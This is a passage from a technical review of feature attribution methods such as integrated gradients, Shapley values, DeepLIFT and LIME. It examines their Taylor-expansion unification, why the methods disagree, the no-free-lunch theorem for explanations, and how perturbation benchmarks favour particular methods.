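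### Gradient times input is not a first-order term

Deng and colleagues describe gradient times input differently from the table above. They say it keeps only the first-order term for each feature. But in an expansion around the baseline, that term uses the gradient at the baseline. In the running example, this gradient is (0, 0), so both first-order terms are zero, whereas gradient times input gives (4, 2).

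The proof avoids this by expanding the function at the input instead of the baseline. The first-order terms of that expansion do contain the gradient at the input, and they describe the linear model f(0) + Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x), which gradient times input implicitly substitutes for the network. This description is valid, but the other methods' shares are defined by the terms of the expansion at the baseline. In that expansion, gradient times input includes every interaction and counts each term kᵢ times.

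Fumagalli and colleagues classify gradient times input as "more than full", which describes the method's weights but not always its scores. When terms have opposite signs, larger weights can make the total smaller. For 1 − e⁻ˣ at x = 3, the output is 0.95, but gradient times input gives 0.15.

Deng and colleagues also checked their formulas numerically on handwritten digits, using a quadratic model and a small sigmoid network. They kept only first- and second-order terms and placed the baseline a small random step from the input. The average error was below 3 per cent for each of the seven methods tested. First- and second-order terms are usually enough when the baseline is this close, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the formulas are with a black baseline. The error for gradient times input was exactly zero on both models, which suggests that they compared the method with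 its own formula.

### Layer-by-layer methods

Six of the fourteen methods pass scores back through a network. Of the results for these six, only the one for epsilon-LRP concerns a whole network. It holds for ReLU networks because Ancona and colleagues proved that epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input in them, so the point about the expansion also applies to this result.

For the other five, including DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the theorems treat one unit as the output and the layer below as the inputs. Within such a step DeepLIFT does equal integrated gradients, and so divides terms by degree. The degrees are those of the layer below, though, not those of the original features. Take a network that computes x₁² and x₂ in its hidden layer and squares their sum at the output:

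(x₁² + x₂)² = x₁⁴ + 2x₁²·x₂ + x₂²

At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the three terms are 1, 2 and 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ two-thirds of the middle term, for scores of (7/3, 5/3). DeepLIFT treats x₁² as a single variable of degree 1 at the output unit, so it gives x₁ half of the middle term, for scores of (2, 2).

No other choice of weights would extend the result to whole networks, because two networks that compute the same function have the same Taylor terms, but DeepLIFT can give their features different scores. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze these methods mainly layer by layer, and they left them out of the numerical check for that reason. It is more accurate to say that they unify nine methods and the local rules of five others.

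### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues express a feature's pure effect (the add-one score), partial effect (the Shapley value) and full effect (the remove-one score) in terms of dividends. The pure effect is the feature's own dividend. The full effect adds the dividends of all larger sets that contain the feature, and the partial effect adds an equal share of each of those dividends. For groups of features, they define corresponding joint effects, which score the group as a block, and interaction effects, which measure what the group produces beyond its individual members and the smaller groups within it.

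Their illustration is the function

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₂·x₃

with independent features that average zero. All three kinds of removal then give the same dividends, with the baseline at the mean, and each summand is the dividend of the features in it. The table gives the weight of each dividend, leaving out x₃, whose weight is always zero here.

| Effect | x₁ | x₂ | x₁·x₂ | x₁·x₂·x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
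| Feature 1, pure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1, partial | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Feature 1, full | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Features 1 and 2 jointly, pure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 jointly, partial | 1 | 1 | 1 | w |
| Features 1 and 2 jointly, full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction of 1 and 2, pure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction of 1 and 2, partial | 0 | 0 | 1 | w |
| Interaction of 1 and 2, full | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

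The weight w depends on how the analyst extends the Shapley value to groups. If the pair counts as a single player, it splits the last term equally with feature 3, so w is 1/2.

At the input (1, 2, 3), the five summands are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 6, and the three kinds of individual effect rank the features differently.

| Effect | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Partial | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
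| Full | 9 | 10 | 9 | 28 |

Feature 3 ranks first by its pure effect but ties for last by its full effect, because it is not in the x₁·x₂ term. Integrated gradients gives the partial scores here, and gradient times input gives the full scores, because each variable appears only to the first power. With higher powers, "partial" covers several different splits, including those used by the Shapley value and integrated gradients.

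A feature's effect can also change sign depending on how the method counts interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's sentiment score for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. It also had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". Both signs make sense, because "but" on its own suggests a complaint, while here it softens "bad".

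### Three principles of fair division

Deng and colleagues use their framework both to describe the methods and to judge them against three principles they propose. A method should account for nearly all of the Taylor terms, give no part of a term to features that the term doesn't involve, and divide each term into shares that add up to the whole term.

| Principle | Methods that fail, according to Deng and colleagues |
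|---|---|
| Low approximation error | Gradient times input, epsilon-LRP, Grad-CAM |
| Nothing to uninvolved features | Occlusion by patches, LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor |
| Complete allocation | Occlusion, occlusion by patches, PredDiff |

Six methods pass all three: integrated gradients, expected gradients, the Shapley value, DeepSHAP (which applies Shapley values at each layer), and DeepLIFT with either its Rescale or RevealCancel rule.

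Methods that violate the second principle have a real fault. LRP-αβ separates the inputs that push a unit up from those that push it down, and Deep Taylor, a special case, assigns the whole output to the inputs that push it up. For the unit x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1), Deep Taylor returns (2, 0), which includes the effect of x₂ in the score of x₁. Patch occlusion also gives every pixel in a patch the effect of the whole patch, even pixels that the model ignores.

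The other exclusions are less convincing. In the expansion around the baseline, gradient times input covers every term, so it satisfies the first principle, but it breaks the third because its shares add up to K. Occlusion fails because it double counts, which is a fault only in a method meant to divide a total.

Between adjacent layers, DeepLIFT gives no credit to an input that doesn't affect the output, but this can fail across a whole network. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two equivalent ReLU networks with different DeepLIFT scores at (3, 1): (3/2, −1/2) and (2, −1). A larger network that adds x₁ to the first network's output and subtracts the second's always outputs x₁, because the two networks cancel. DeepLIFT still gives scores of (5/2, 1/2) at (3, 1), so x₂ gets credit even though it never affects the output.

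Several methods pass because the second and third principles require only that the shares of a term go to the features involved and add up to 1. Equal shares meet these requirements, as do shares by degree and even a rule that gives each term entirely to its first feature in alphabetical order. In the running example, any pair of scores (c, 2 − c) is acceptable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, for linear methods, the two requirements are completeness and a zero score for unused features, restated for synergies. The principles are therefore mostly familiar axioms, and they can't single out one method.

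*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* describes a large family of methods that satisfy these axioms. Each method follows a path from baseline to input and credits each feature with the change in output caused by its movement. In the running example, a path that changes x₁ first and then x₂ gives (0, 2), and the reverse order gives (2, 0). The Shapley value averages the attributions from these two paths, and integrated gradients uses the straight line between the endpoints.

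Further axioms narrow the family. One requires that no feature score below zero if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input, whichever features move first. Together with linearity, this leaves only averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction, which include both the Shapley value and integrated gradients. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* extends the result to networks with ReLU and max units. Among single paths, two more conditions select the straight line: interchangeable features with equal values and baselines must get equal scores, and scores must not change with the units of measurement. The Shapley value from a fixed baseline also meets both conditions and is excluded only because it averages many paths. The paper's reason for preferring a single path is that it takes less computation, not that it is fairer.

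Deng and colleagues compared their principles with two existing tests. Methods that satisfy all three principles usually predicted the effect of perturbing digit images better, and on ImageNet pictures they were slightly better at placing their top pixels inside a box that people had drawn around the object. The first result is unsurprising, since methods that count interactions repeatedly will tend to misjudge the effect of removing many pixels. The second test mostly measures agreement with human expectations, as they point out. They also say that satisfying the principles does not make a method ideal and that the right choice depends on the task. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it "improbable" that one best method exists, and the remaining freedom in how to divide interactions between features supports their view.

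### Networks without a Taylor series

A ReLU has a kink, so many ReLU networks have no Taylor series that describes them at both the baseline and the input. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 everywhere near the baseline (0, 0), so its Taylor series there is 0 for every input, but its actual output at (2, 1) is 2.

This doesn't affect the dividends, which are computed from masked outputs alone. Here they are 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1 for the pair. Splitting the pair's dividend equally between the two features gives the Shapley values, (1.5, 0.5), and crediting it in full to each feature gives the occlusion scores, (2, 1). The problem arises only for methods whose shares depend on degrees.

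Deng and colleagues reply that one can replace each ReLU with a softplus, (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)), a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as β grows. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* supports part of this reply by showing that the integrated gradients scores on a ReLU network match those on softplus approximations. The approximation can also give scores where the original function has none. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives, but its softplus version gives scores of (1/2, 1/2).

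However, the series of a smooth function can still diverge at the input. In the example, z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 moves from −1 to 2, a distance of 3. The softplus series around z = −1 converges only within a distance of √(1 + π²/β²). For β = 1 this is 3.3, so the series converges at the input, but the approximation is poor, with an output of 0.31 instead of 0 at the baseline. For β = 2 it is 1.9, so the series diverges at the input. Raising β further improves the approximation but shrinks the range of convergence.

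Fumagalli and colleagues explicitly require convergence in their version of the theorem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead write that the Taylor approximations of an analytic function converge throughout the region of interest, which is not always true. The Taylor series for tanh(x) around zero, for example, converges only for |x| < π/2.

A better repair is to approximate the network with polynomials, which can match a smooth network's outputs and gradients as closely as desired within any box. A polynomial has finitely many terms, so its shares by degree are exact. As the approximation improves, the polynomial's integrated gradients scores approach the network's, so the rule kᵢ/K still describes integrated gradients as a limit. But different polynomials can approximate the same network with very different terms, so an individual term may mean nothing.

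The objection also matters less for recent architectures. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU are now standard, and it handles the remaining ReLU networks by averaging the model over normally distributed noise. The Taylor series of the exact GELU converges everywhere, while that of SiLU around zero converges only for |z| < π. In transformers, the divisions in the attention and normalisation layers can make the model's Taylor series diverge even when every activation is a GELU.

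## How much of observed disagreement comes from interactions and correlated features

Integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value can differ on a smooth model only if features interact, and marginal and conditional removal can differ only if features depend on one another. How much these two causes matter in practice depends on the models and data, and on how much disagreement has other causes.

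### How far apart the methods are

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which form 15 pairs.

| Data | Features | Models | Predictions explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 7 | Logistic regression, neural network, two tree ensembles | 1,198 |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 20 | The same four types | 200 |
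| AG News (news sentences) | Words | LSTM | 7,600 |
| PASCAL VOC (photographs) | Pixels or image regions | ResNet-18 | 1,449 |

Tree ensembles have no useful gradients, so on those they ran only LIME and KernelSHAP.

In the study, a rank correlation below 0.5 counts as non-trivial disagreement. For the COMPAS network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On the news sentences, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.273 and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.113. For most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same position in both rankings.

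These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the agreement expected by chance. Two random rankings of n features put the same feature in a given position with probability 1/n, so the expected rank agreement is 0.14 on COMPAS, 0.05 on German Credit and about 0.02 for an average news sentence of roughly 44 words. Krishna and colleagues found lower rank agreement on German Credit than on COMPAS and suggest the larger number of features as a reason. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the credit models contain more interactions.

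On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.8977 between LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on the size of the image units, since LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and the gradient methods scored single pixels. But the two pairs differ in method as well as unit size, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The regions came from maps that outline objects, and such maps often contain only a few. With two regions, LIME with equally weighted masks returns exactly the Shapley values. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, however, can rank pixels differently even on a linear model, because only integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

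The same difference in target appears in the tabular results. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed more. Krishna and colleagues found this pattern for both the logistic regressions and the networks.

Interactions can't explain disagreement between attribution methods for logistic regression. The output depends on the features only through one weighted sum, so the gradient is proportional to the same weights at every input. The gradient and SmoothGrad therefore rank the features identically. Gradient times input and integrated gradients also rank them identically to each other if both use a zero baseline. Any difference in ranking between the two pairs comes entirely from multiplying by the feature values, whether or not the features are correlated.

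Disagreement was similar or stronger for the networks compared with the logistic regressions. Interactions could account for some of that increase, but so could curvature in single features. Krishna and colleagues set out to show that disagreement is common, not to find its causes, and we can't tell from their results how much each cause contributed.

### Disagreement without either cause

Koenen and Wright simulated data with neither interactions nor correlated features, so their study serves as a control for both. In each simulation, they trained at least 200 neural networks on outcomes that summed a separate effect for each feature, plus noise. In most tests, they used 12 features and computed the correlation between a method's scores for each feature and that feature's true effects over 1,000 test rows.

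With standardised features, the methods mostly agreed, except for plain gradients and LRP-αβ. Without standardisation, methods with an implicit zero baseline did worse, especially when effects were nonlinear.

Adding a constant to a feature's scores leaves the correlation unchanged but can change the rank measures of Krishna and colleagues. Moving the baseline from zero to the mean can therefore reverse a ranking even in a linear model, where each feature's two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 across the dataset. Koenen and Wright found both effects when they repeated the COMPAS comparison. Except for plain gradients, the methods' scores for each feature correlated highly across defendants, but the methods often ranked the features differently for a single defendant.

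In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and each method had to identify those 10. The gradient, which had tracked the true effects poorly, identified them nearly perfectly when the effects were linear. That makes sense, because a feature that matters has a steep slope even when its current value contributes nothing to the prediction.

So a large part of what the usual measures record can appear in models with no interactions at all.

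### Regions with weaker interactions

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) removes most of these other causes by design. It compares each feature's pure effect, Shapley value and full effect, which are closely related to partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance, respectively. All three scores use marginal removal, the same units and the same reference data, so only interactions can make them differ.

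In a simplified version of their opening example, a model outputs x₁ if x₃ is at least 0, and x₂ otherwise. All features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. At the input (0.8, −0.4, 0.5), x₃ has a pure effect of 0, a Shapley value of 0.3 and a full effect of 0.6. If the analyst draws replacement values only from rows where x₃ is at least 0, the model always outputs x₁, so all three scores of x₃ are 0.

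Laberge and colleagues use a decision tree to find regions of the data where features interact less, choosing each split to reduce a measure of interaction as much as possible. They trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees on six tabular datasets, with five random seeds each, for 60 models. For every model they grew nine trees, one for each combination of three interaction measures and three depths (one, two or three splits).

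The paper measures disagreement as the squared distance between two sets of scores. It notes that halving every score cuts the disagreement to a quarter, even though no ranking changes. Scores shrink within a region because predictions there are closer to their own average. Even trees with random splits consistently reduced disagreement.

Laberge and colleagues therefore compared their trees with random trees and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output. The regression trees produced the smallest scores, but their regions reduced disagreement less than the regions chosen to weaken interactions. This is good evidence that interactions matter beyond the effect of smaller scores. The evidence would be stronger if it included rankings, which practitioners care about most, but the researchers left them out because rankings are hard to analyse mathematically.

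In their bike-rental example, a random forest predicts hourly rentals. The full effects ranked "working day" second in importance, SHAP ranked it fourth, and the pure effects gave it no importance. Every tree they grew on this dataset split first on working days. The model predicts peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so whether it is a working day matters a lot at a given hour but little on average.

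The choice of objective mattered less. In 7 of 12 comparisons, the three measures of interaction led to significantly different amounts of disagreement, and the gap between pure and full effects led to the least each time. This is unsurprising because that gap is itself one of the disagreements. SHAP is not an independent check on the result either. When all interactions involve only two features, the Shapley value lies exactly halfway between the pure and full effects, so narrowing the gap also brings SHAP closer to both.

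### Adding correlated features

When features are correlated, conditional removal can create interactions in the value function that the model does not have. Fumagalli and colleagues explored this with four normally distributed features at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Their formulas for two features show how large the effect can be, for example when applied to the linear model x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), where both features are standard normal.

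| Score of x₁ | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal, any effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional, pure effect | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Conditional, Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional, full effect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the pure effect is 19 times the full effect, although the model only adds two numbers. The pure effect is large because x₁ alone predicts x₂ well, so x₁ gets credit for both. The full effect is small because x₁ adds almost nothing once x₂ is known. The Shapley values match here only because the two inputs are equal. At (1, 2), the conditional Shapley value of x₁ would be 0.55.

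A divergence between pure and full effects under conditional removal therefore isn't enough to conclude that the model combines features in a complicated way. The two effects can even have opposite signs, as they did for "but" in Fumagalli and colleagues' film-review sentence, though one illustrative sentence doesn't show how often this happens.

Herbinger and colleagues study both causes by changing one choice at a time. They prove that when the removal operation is fixed, the gap between two summaries is a weighted sum of interactions in the value function. When the summary is fixed, the gap between marginal and conditional removal depends only on how the conditional distribution differs from the marginal one. They then grow trees to shrink each gap separately.

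Their main numerical test uses the bike-rental data with ten features and three models: gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. They learned the regions on training data and measured disagreement on test data, averaging over five seeds. The table gives the percentage of the original disagreement that remained, as a range over the three models. "Importance" means a feature's effect on the model's error over the whole dataset.

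| What the two methods treat differently | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, single predictions | 26–30 | 10–12 | 3–4 |
| Interactions, importance | 36–42 | 12–16 | 3–6 |
| Correlation, single predictions | 36–37 | 15–18 | 11–16 |
| Correlation, importance | 21–26 | 6–10 | 2–5 |

These reductions are large, and measuring them on test data rules out simple overfitting. The two methods in the first row differ only in how they count interactions, so by the theorem interactions cause all of their disagreement, not just 96 per cent of it. The percentages measure how well a few regions can weaken those interactions.

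Almost any narrowing of the data weakens interactions to some extent. In the model x₁·x₂, with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the gap between the pure and full effects is x₁·x₂ itself. Halving the range of x₂ changes the gap to x₁ times the difference between x₂ and its new average, which cuts the gap's mean square to a quarter. Three successive halvings leave 25, 6 and then 1.6 per cent of the original squared disagreement, even though the model is still x₁·x₂ in every region. If the percentages in the table are squared distances, which the framework permits, then a smooth product with no special regions would show a similar decline. The table also lacks a comparison with random or ordinary regression trees, and random trees had already reduced disagreement in the earlier study.

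Herbinger and colleagues say their method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working and non-working days, and may need many regions when effects vary smoothly. For single predictions, 11 to 16 per cent of the gap between marginal and conditional removal remained after three levels. Some of this may come from errors in estimating the conditional averages, since few observations in a small region share a given temperature or humidity. Because each row of the table has its own regions, the results also don't show that one small set of regions would make every method agree.

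Agreement within a region can also come from changing the question. In an example from the same paper, the model is 3x₁·x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₃ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₄ is normal with mean x₃ and standard deviation 1. At x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 2, these are the scores of x₄:

| Score of x₄ | All data | Only rows with x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, pure or full effect | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional, pure effect | 4.96 | 2 |
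| Conditional, full effect | 2 | 2 |

Herbinger and colleagues list the two conditional effects as equal over all the data, but they differ because x₃ alone already predicts part of x₄. The scores agree in the region because x₃ is constant there and so carries no information about x₄. The split also changes the baseline, since x₄ averages 0 over all the data and 1 in the region. The marginal score of 4 was therefore not an error, because it and the score of 2 in the region measure distance from different averages.

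### Grouping features

An analyst can also merge features that interact and score them as one, instead of splitting the data. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that interactions between groups cause the methods they study to disagree. The faithfulness metrics they consider measure how well scores predict the effect of altering the input, and these metrics often rank explanation methods differently. When the groups don't interact, one set of group scores is best by all of these metrics.

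For x₁·x₂ + x₃ at the input (1, 2, 3) with a zero baseline, the pure effects are (0, 0, 3), the Shapley values are (1, 1, 3) and the occlusion scores are (2, 2, 3). If x₁ and x₂ form one group, all three methods assign 2 to the group and 3 to x₃. Integrated gradients gives the same group scores, because by completeness the scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to the output of x₁·x₂. Removing any combination of these groups then lowers the output by the sum of their scores, so a test that compares the two shows no error.

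Laberge and Ahmad compare partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance on tabular data. On images they use occlusion, LIME, integrated gradients, SHAP, RISE and ArchAttribute, which scores a group by adding it to the baseline. This range of methods matters because the regional studies cover only methods that use masks. For RISE, the result holds only if the method is modified to subtract the mean output with the group removed.

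Laberge and Ahmad report that grouping features reduces disagreement on both kinds of data. This is weaker evidence for the theory than the proof is, because merging enough features eventually removes the disagreement for any model. When all the features are in one group, every method that measures the change from the baseline gives that group the same score, f(x) − f(x′). A fair test therefore has to compare groups chosen for their interactions with other groupings of about the same size. Even then, agreement on a group's total doesn't show how much each feature contributed, which may be what the user wanted to know.

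In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) approached the question from the opposite direction by training neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between explanation methods. Laberge and colleagues note that this made the networks more linear in their inputs. Because the penalty applied to the explanations and nobody chose regions or groups, the change in the model is a useful independent sign that its shape drives disagreement. It doesn't isolate the effect of interactions, though, because a more linear model also has less curvature in each feature.

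## What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Han and colleagues argue that if attribution methods fit a model over different neighbourhoods, no single explanation works on all of those neighbourhoods. They call this result a no-free-lunch theorem for explanation methods. The theorem is correct, but it proves less than its name suggests.

### The theorem and its proof

Let G be a class of simple models, such as straight lines, and let ℓ(f, g, x) be the loss of the simple model g at the input x. The theorem defines the distance between the model f and the whole class as

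d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

In words, find the worst loss of each simple model over all inputs, then take the smallest of these worst losses.

By the theorem, if any explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its greatest loss is at least d(f, G).

The proof constructs the new neighbourhood as the straight line from the explained input to the input where g* has its greatest loss, with all points equally likely. The greatest loss of g* on this line is therefore its greatest loss anywhere. This loss is at least d(f, G), because no simple model's greatest loss is below d(f, G).

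The proof never uses ε, so the result holds for every member of G, including one picked at random. Han and colleagues add that the proof makes no assumptions about the type of input. It does need a small change when inputs are sets of yes/no answers, because the points on a line between two such sets are not themselves sets of yes/no answers. Putting all the probability on the worst input fixes this.

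### Three lines for one parabola

Let the model be f(x) = x² for inputs between −1 and 1, let G contain all straight lines, and let the loss be the squared error. The horizontal line at 1/2 differs from the parabola by 1/2 at −1, 0 and 1, and by less elsewhere, so its largest squared error is 1/4.

No line does better. For any line g, the sum g(−1) − 2g(0) + g(1) is 0, while the same sum for the parabola is 2. The same sum of the differences between the parabola and the line must therefore be 2, which is impossible if all three differences are smaller than 1/2 in absolute value. Therefore d(f, G) = 1/4.

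Suppose the input to explain is x = 1. The gradient there is 2, so the tangent is 2x − 1. It is exact at 1, but at −1 it equals −3 while the parabola equals 1, a squared error of 16. The proof's neighbourhood is then the whole interval, and 16 is well above the guaranteed minimum of 1/4.

A mask-based method with a baseline of 0 runs the model only at 0 and 1. It returns the line y = x, which matches the model at both points however the masks are weighted. The table gives each line's worst squared error on three sets of inputs.

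| Line | Inputs from 0.9 to 1 | Masked inputs, 0 and 1 | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent, 2x − 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 16 |
| Mask fit, x | 0.0081 | 0 | 4 |
| Horizontal, 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each line has the smallest error in one column, which supports Han and colleagues' conclusion that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. But the theorem alone doesn't establish this. The horizontal line's squared error never exceeds 1/4 on any neighbourhood, so it only just satisfies the theorem, and the theorem doesn't rule out that it is also the best line everywhere. A simpler argument shows that no line is best everywhere. Wherever a line misses the parabola, some other line meets the parabola at that input and has a smaller error close to it.

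### What does not follow

The neighbourhood in the proof extends to wherever the explanation is worst, which may be far from the input the user asked about. Within a distance r of 1, the tangent's squared error is at most r⁴. If we allow inputs from −10 to 10, d(f, G) rises from 1/4 to 2,500, but the tangent remains just as accurate near 1.

A limit on the model's curvature also limits a tangent's error. If the second derivative never exceeds 2 in size, as here, the error at distance r is at most r². Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of inputs by more than the prediction itself does. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, they prove that the gradient at one input is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the user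 also knows that the model has small gradients and little curvature.

A later theorem by Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, uses average loss instead of the maximum. Suppose the explanation and the true model have nearly equal loss over the original data, but in some region the explanation's loss is higher by δ on average. Moving a share λ of the probability into that region makes the explanation's average loss exceed the model's by at least λδ minus the small original difference. For the tangent, the squared error is at least 13 for every input between −1 and −0.9, so moving 1 per cent of the probability there produces an average error of at least 0.13. Li calls this a small shift, but although it moves little probability, it moves it to the opposite end of the interval from the input.

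Neither theorem helps to rank methods once the analyst has chosen a neighbourhood and a loss, because the best simple model is then by definition whichever minimises the average loss there. Han and colleagues' theorem also has no content if the model f belongs to G, because d(f, G) is then zero.

The name comes from theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In the best-known version, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem about explanations concerns the worst case for one explanation of one model rather than an average, and it does not imply that all methods perform equally well. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is 3.2 for the tangent and 0.12 for the horizontal line, so some explanations can be much better than others on average.

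### Setting features to zero or adding noise

To illustrate the theorem, Han and colleagues ran perturbation tests on their life-expectancy and credit models. For 100 test inputs, they ranked the features by each method's scores, altered the top k or the bottom k, and measured the absolute change in the prediction. The change should be large for the top features and small for the bottom ones. In one version, they set the features to zero, the minimum after they had scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. In the other, they added normally distributed noise.

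LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced features with zeros. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise. This held for both datasets, all the models, and both the top and bottom features.

But one of those models was a linear regression, for which d(f, G) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The methods must therefore split for another reason, which is that the two tests favor different attributions. In the earlier example, 3x₁ + 5x₂ at (2, 1), setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 6, and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5. Noise with standard deviation σ changes the output by about 2.4σ on average if added to x₁ and 4σ if added to x₂. A method that returns the weights times the input, (6, 5), therefore does well on the first test, and one that returns the weights, (3, 5), does well on the second.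 The networks were only slightly more accurate than the regressions, so the same cause probably explains most of their results too.

### Benchmarks that share a method's perturbation

Many benchmarks for attribution methods are perturbation tests of this kind, so the choice of perturbation may determine which method wins. Covert and colleagues' deletion tests on handwritten digits had already shown this for two sets of Shapley values. Another early sign appears in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, where, in tests on 1,000 images, integrated gradients with a blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

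Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tried to prove the effect for linear models. Their version of the deletion test replaces features one after another and adds up the model's outputs, with a lower total counting as better. They show that when the replacement value is zero, removing features in order of weight times input gives the lowest total, which favours gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE.

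They also state that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but their proof has the order backwards. Such noise raises each feature by 1/2 on average. In the example above, the output starts at 11. Altering x₂ first, which is the gradient's order, gives 13.5 and then 15, a total of 28.5. Altering x₁ first gives 12.5 and then 15, a lower total of 27.5. The gradient's order is therefore the worst possible in this test. It would be the best if the test measured the size of the change instead, as Han and colleagues did. The broader point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when the test adds noise, and on the weights times the input when it sets features to zero.

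Their experiments support it too. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, an image network, using over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The ranking under the deletion test depended strongly on what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion test, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, gave more stable rankings. However, about 80 per cent of its score came from images unlike those the network had trained on, so the stability may be due more to how the network handles strange images than to the explanations. Rankings based on the insertion score minus the deletion score also changed with the replacement.

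Picard and colleagues propose replacing pixels with those of an image optimised to produce no activity in the network's penultimate layer. This removed more information than the usual replacements and kept the images closer to the training data. But it is still one particular perturbation, and would presumably favour attribution methods that use the same image as their baseline.

A more modest precaution is to run the test with several replacements. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for the image network VMamba, uses the average colour in its main test and repeats the test with blurred pixels because the results depend on the replacement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) goes further and benchmarks the perturbations themselves, on a network that detects floods in radar images.

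A method's win under its own perturbation is poor evidence that it is better in general, because the test favours it. The result still matters to someone who cares about that exact perturbation, such as an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails and reads zero. A win under a perturbation that favours the method's rivals would be more convincing evidence that it is better in general.

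### Choosing by model recovery

Han and colleagues propose a rule called model recovery for choosing a method. If the model f is simple enough to belong to G, the explanation should be identical to f. More exactly, there must be some noise distribution, of the type the method uses, for which the fit returns g* = f. They derive different recommendations for three types of data.

| Data | Recommended methods |
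|---|---|
| Continuous, such as income | Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or integrated gradients and gradient times input without the final multiplication |
| Binary, such as whether a word is present | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion |
| Discrete with more than two values | None of the eight; design a method with discrete noise |

For continuous data, five of the eight methods fail the rule in their usual form because they return the weights times the input. But the investment example showed that those scores can be just as correct as the weights. The rule favours the weights because it assumes the user wants to reproduce the model, and someone asking about a single prediction may not want to.

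Han and colleagues give another reason to distrust masks for continuous data. Suppose the model is sin(wx) and the surrogate can also be a sine wave, so recovery is possible in principle. At x = 1 with a zero baseline, masks produce only the inputs 0 and 1. If w = π, the output is zero at both, and no fit can distinguish this model from one that always outputs zero. They say that recovery fails once w reaches a multiple of π/x, but it can fail sooner. The output at x = 1 is 0.84 for both w = 1 and w = 2.14, so these two models can't be distinguished using masks either. Adding normally distributed noise to the input instead would reveal the rest of the curve.

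The recommendation for binary data also needs a condition, because KernelSHAP and occlusion recover the model only if every feature has the value 1. For 3x₁ + 5x₂ at (1, 0), x₂ is already 0, so masking never changes it, and both methods return (3, 0) and miss the weight 5. The condition holds for the words present in a text but not for an applicant who answers some questions "no".

With discrete data, masks skip some values. For a house with three bedrooms, masking compares three bedrooms with zero and leaves out one and two. Versions of LIME and SHAP that draw replacements from the data do include the other values, so the existing options are slightly better than they appear in the table. But their surrogates record only whether the analyst kept the feature, so they average over the replacement values.

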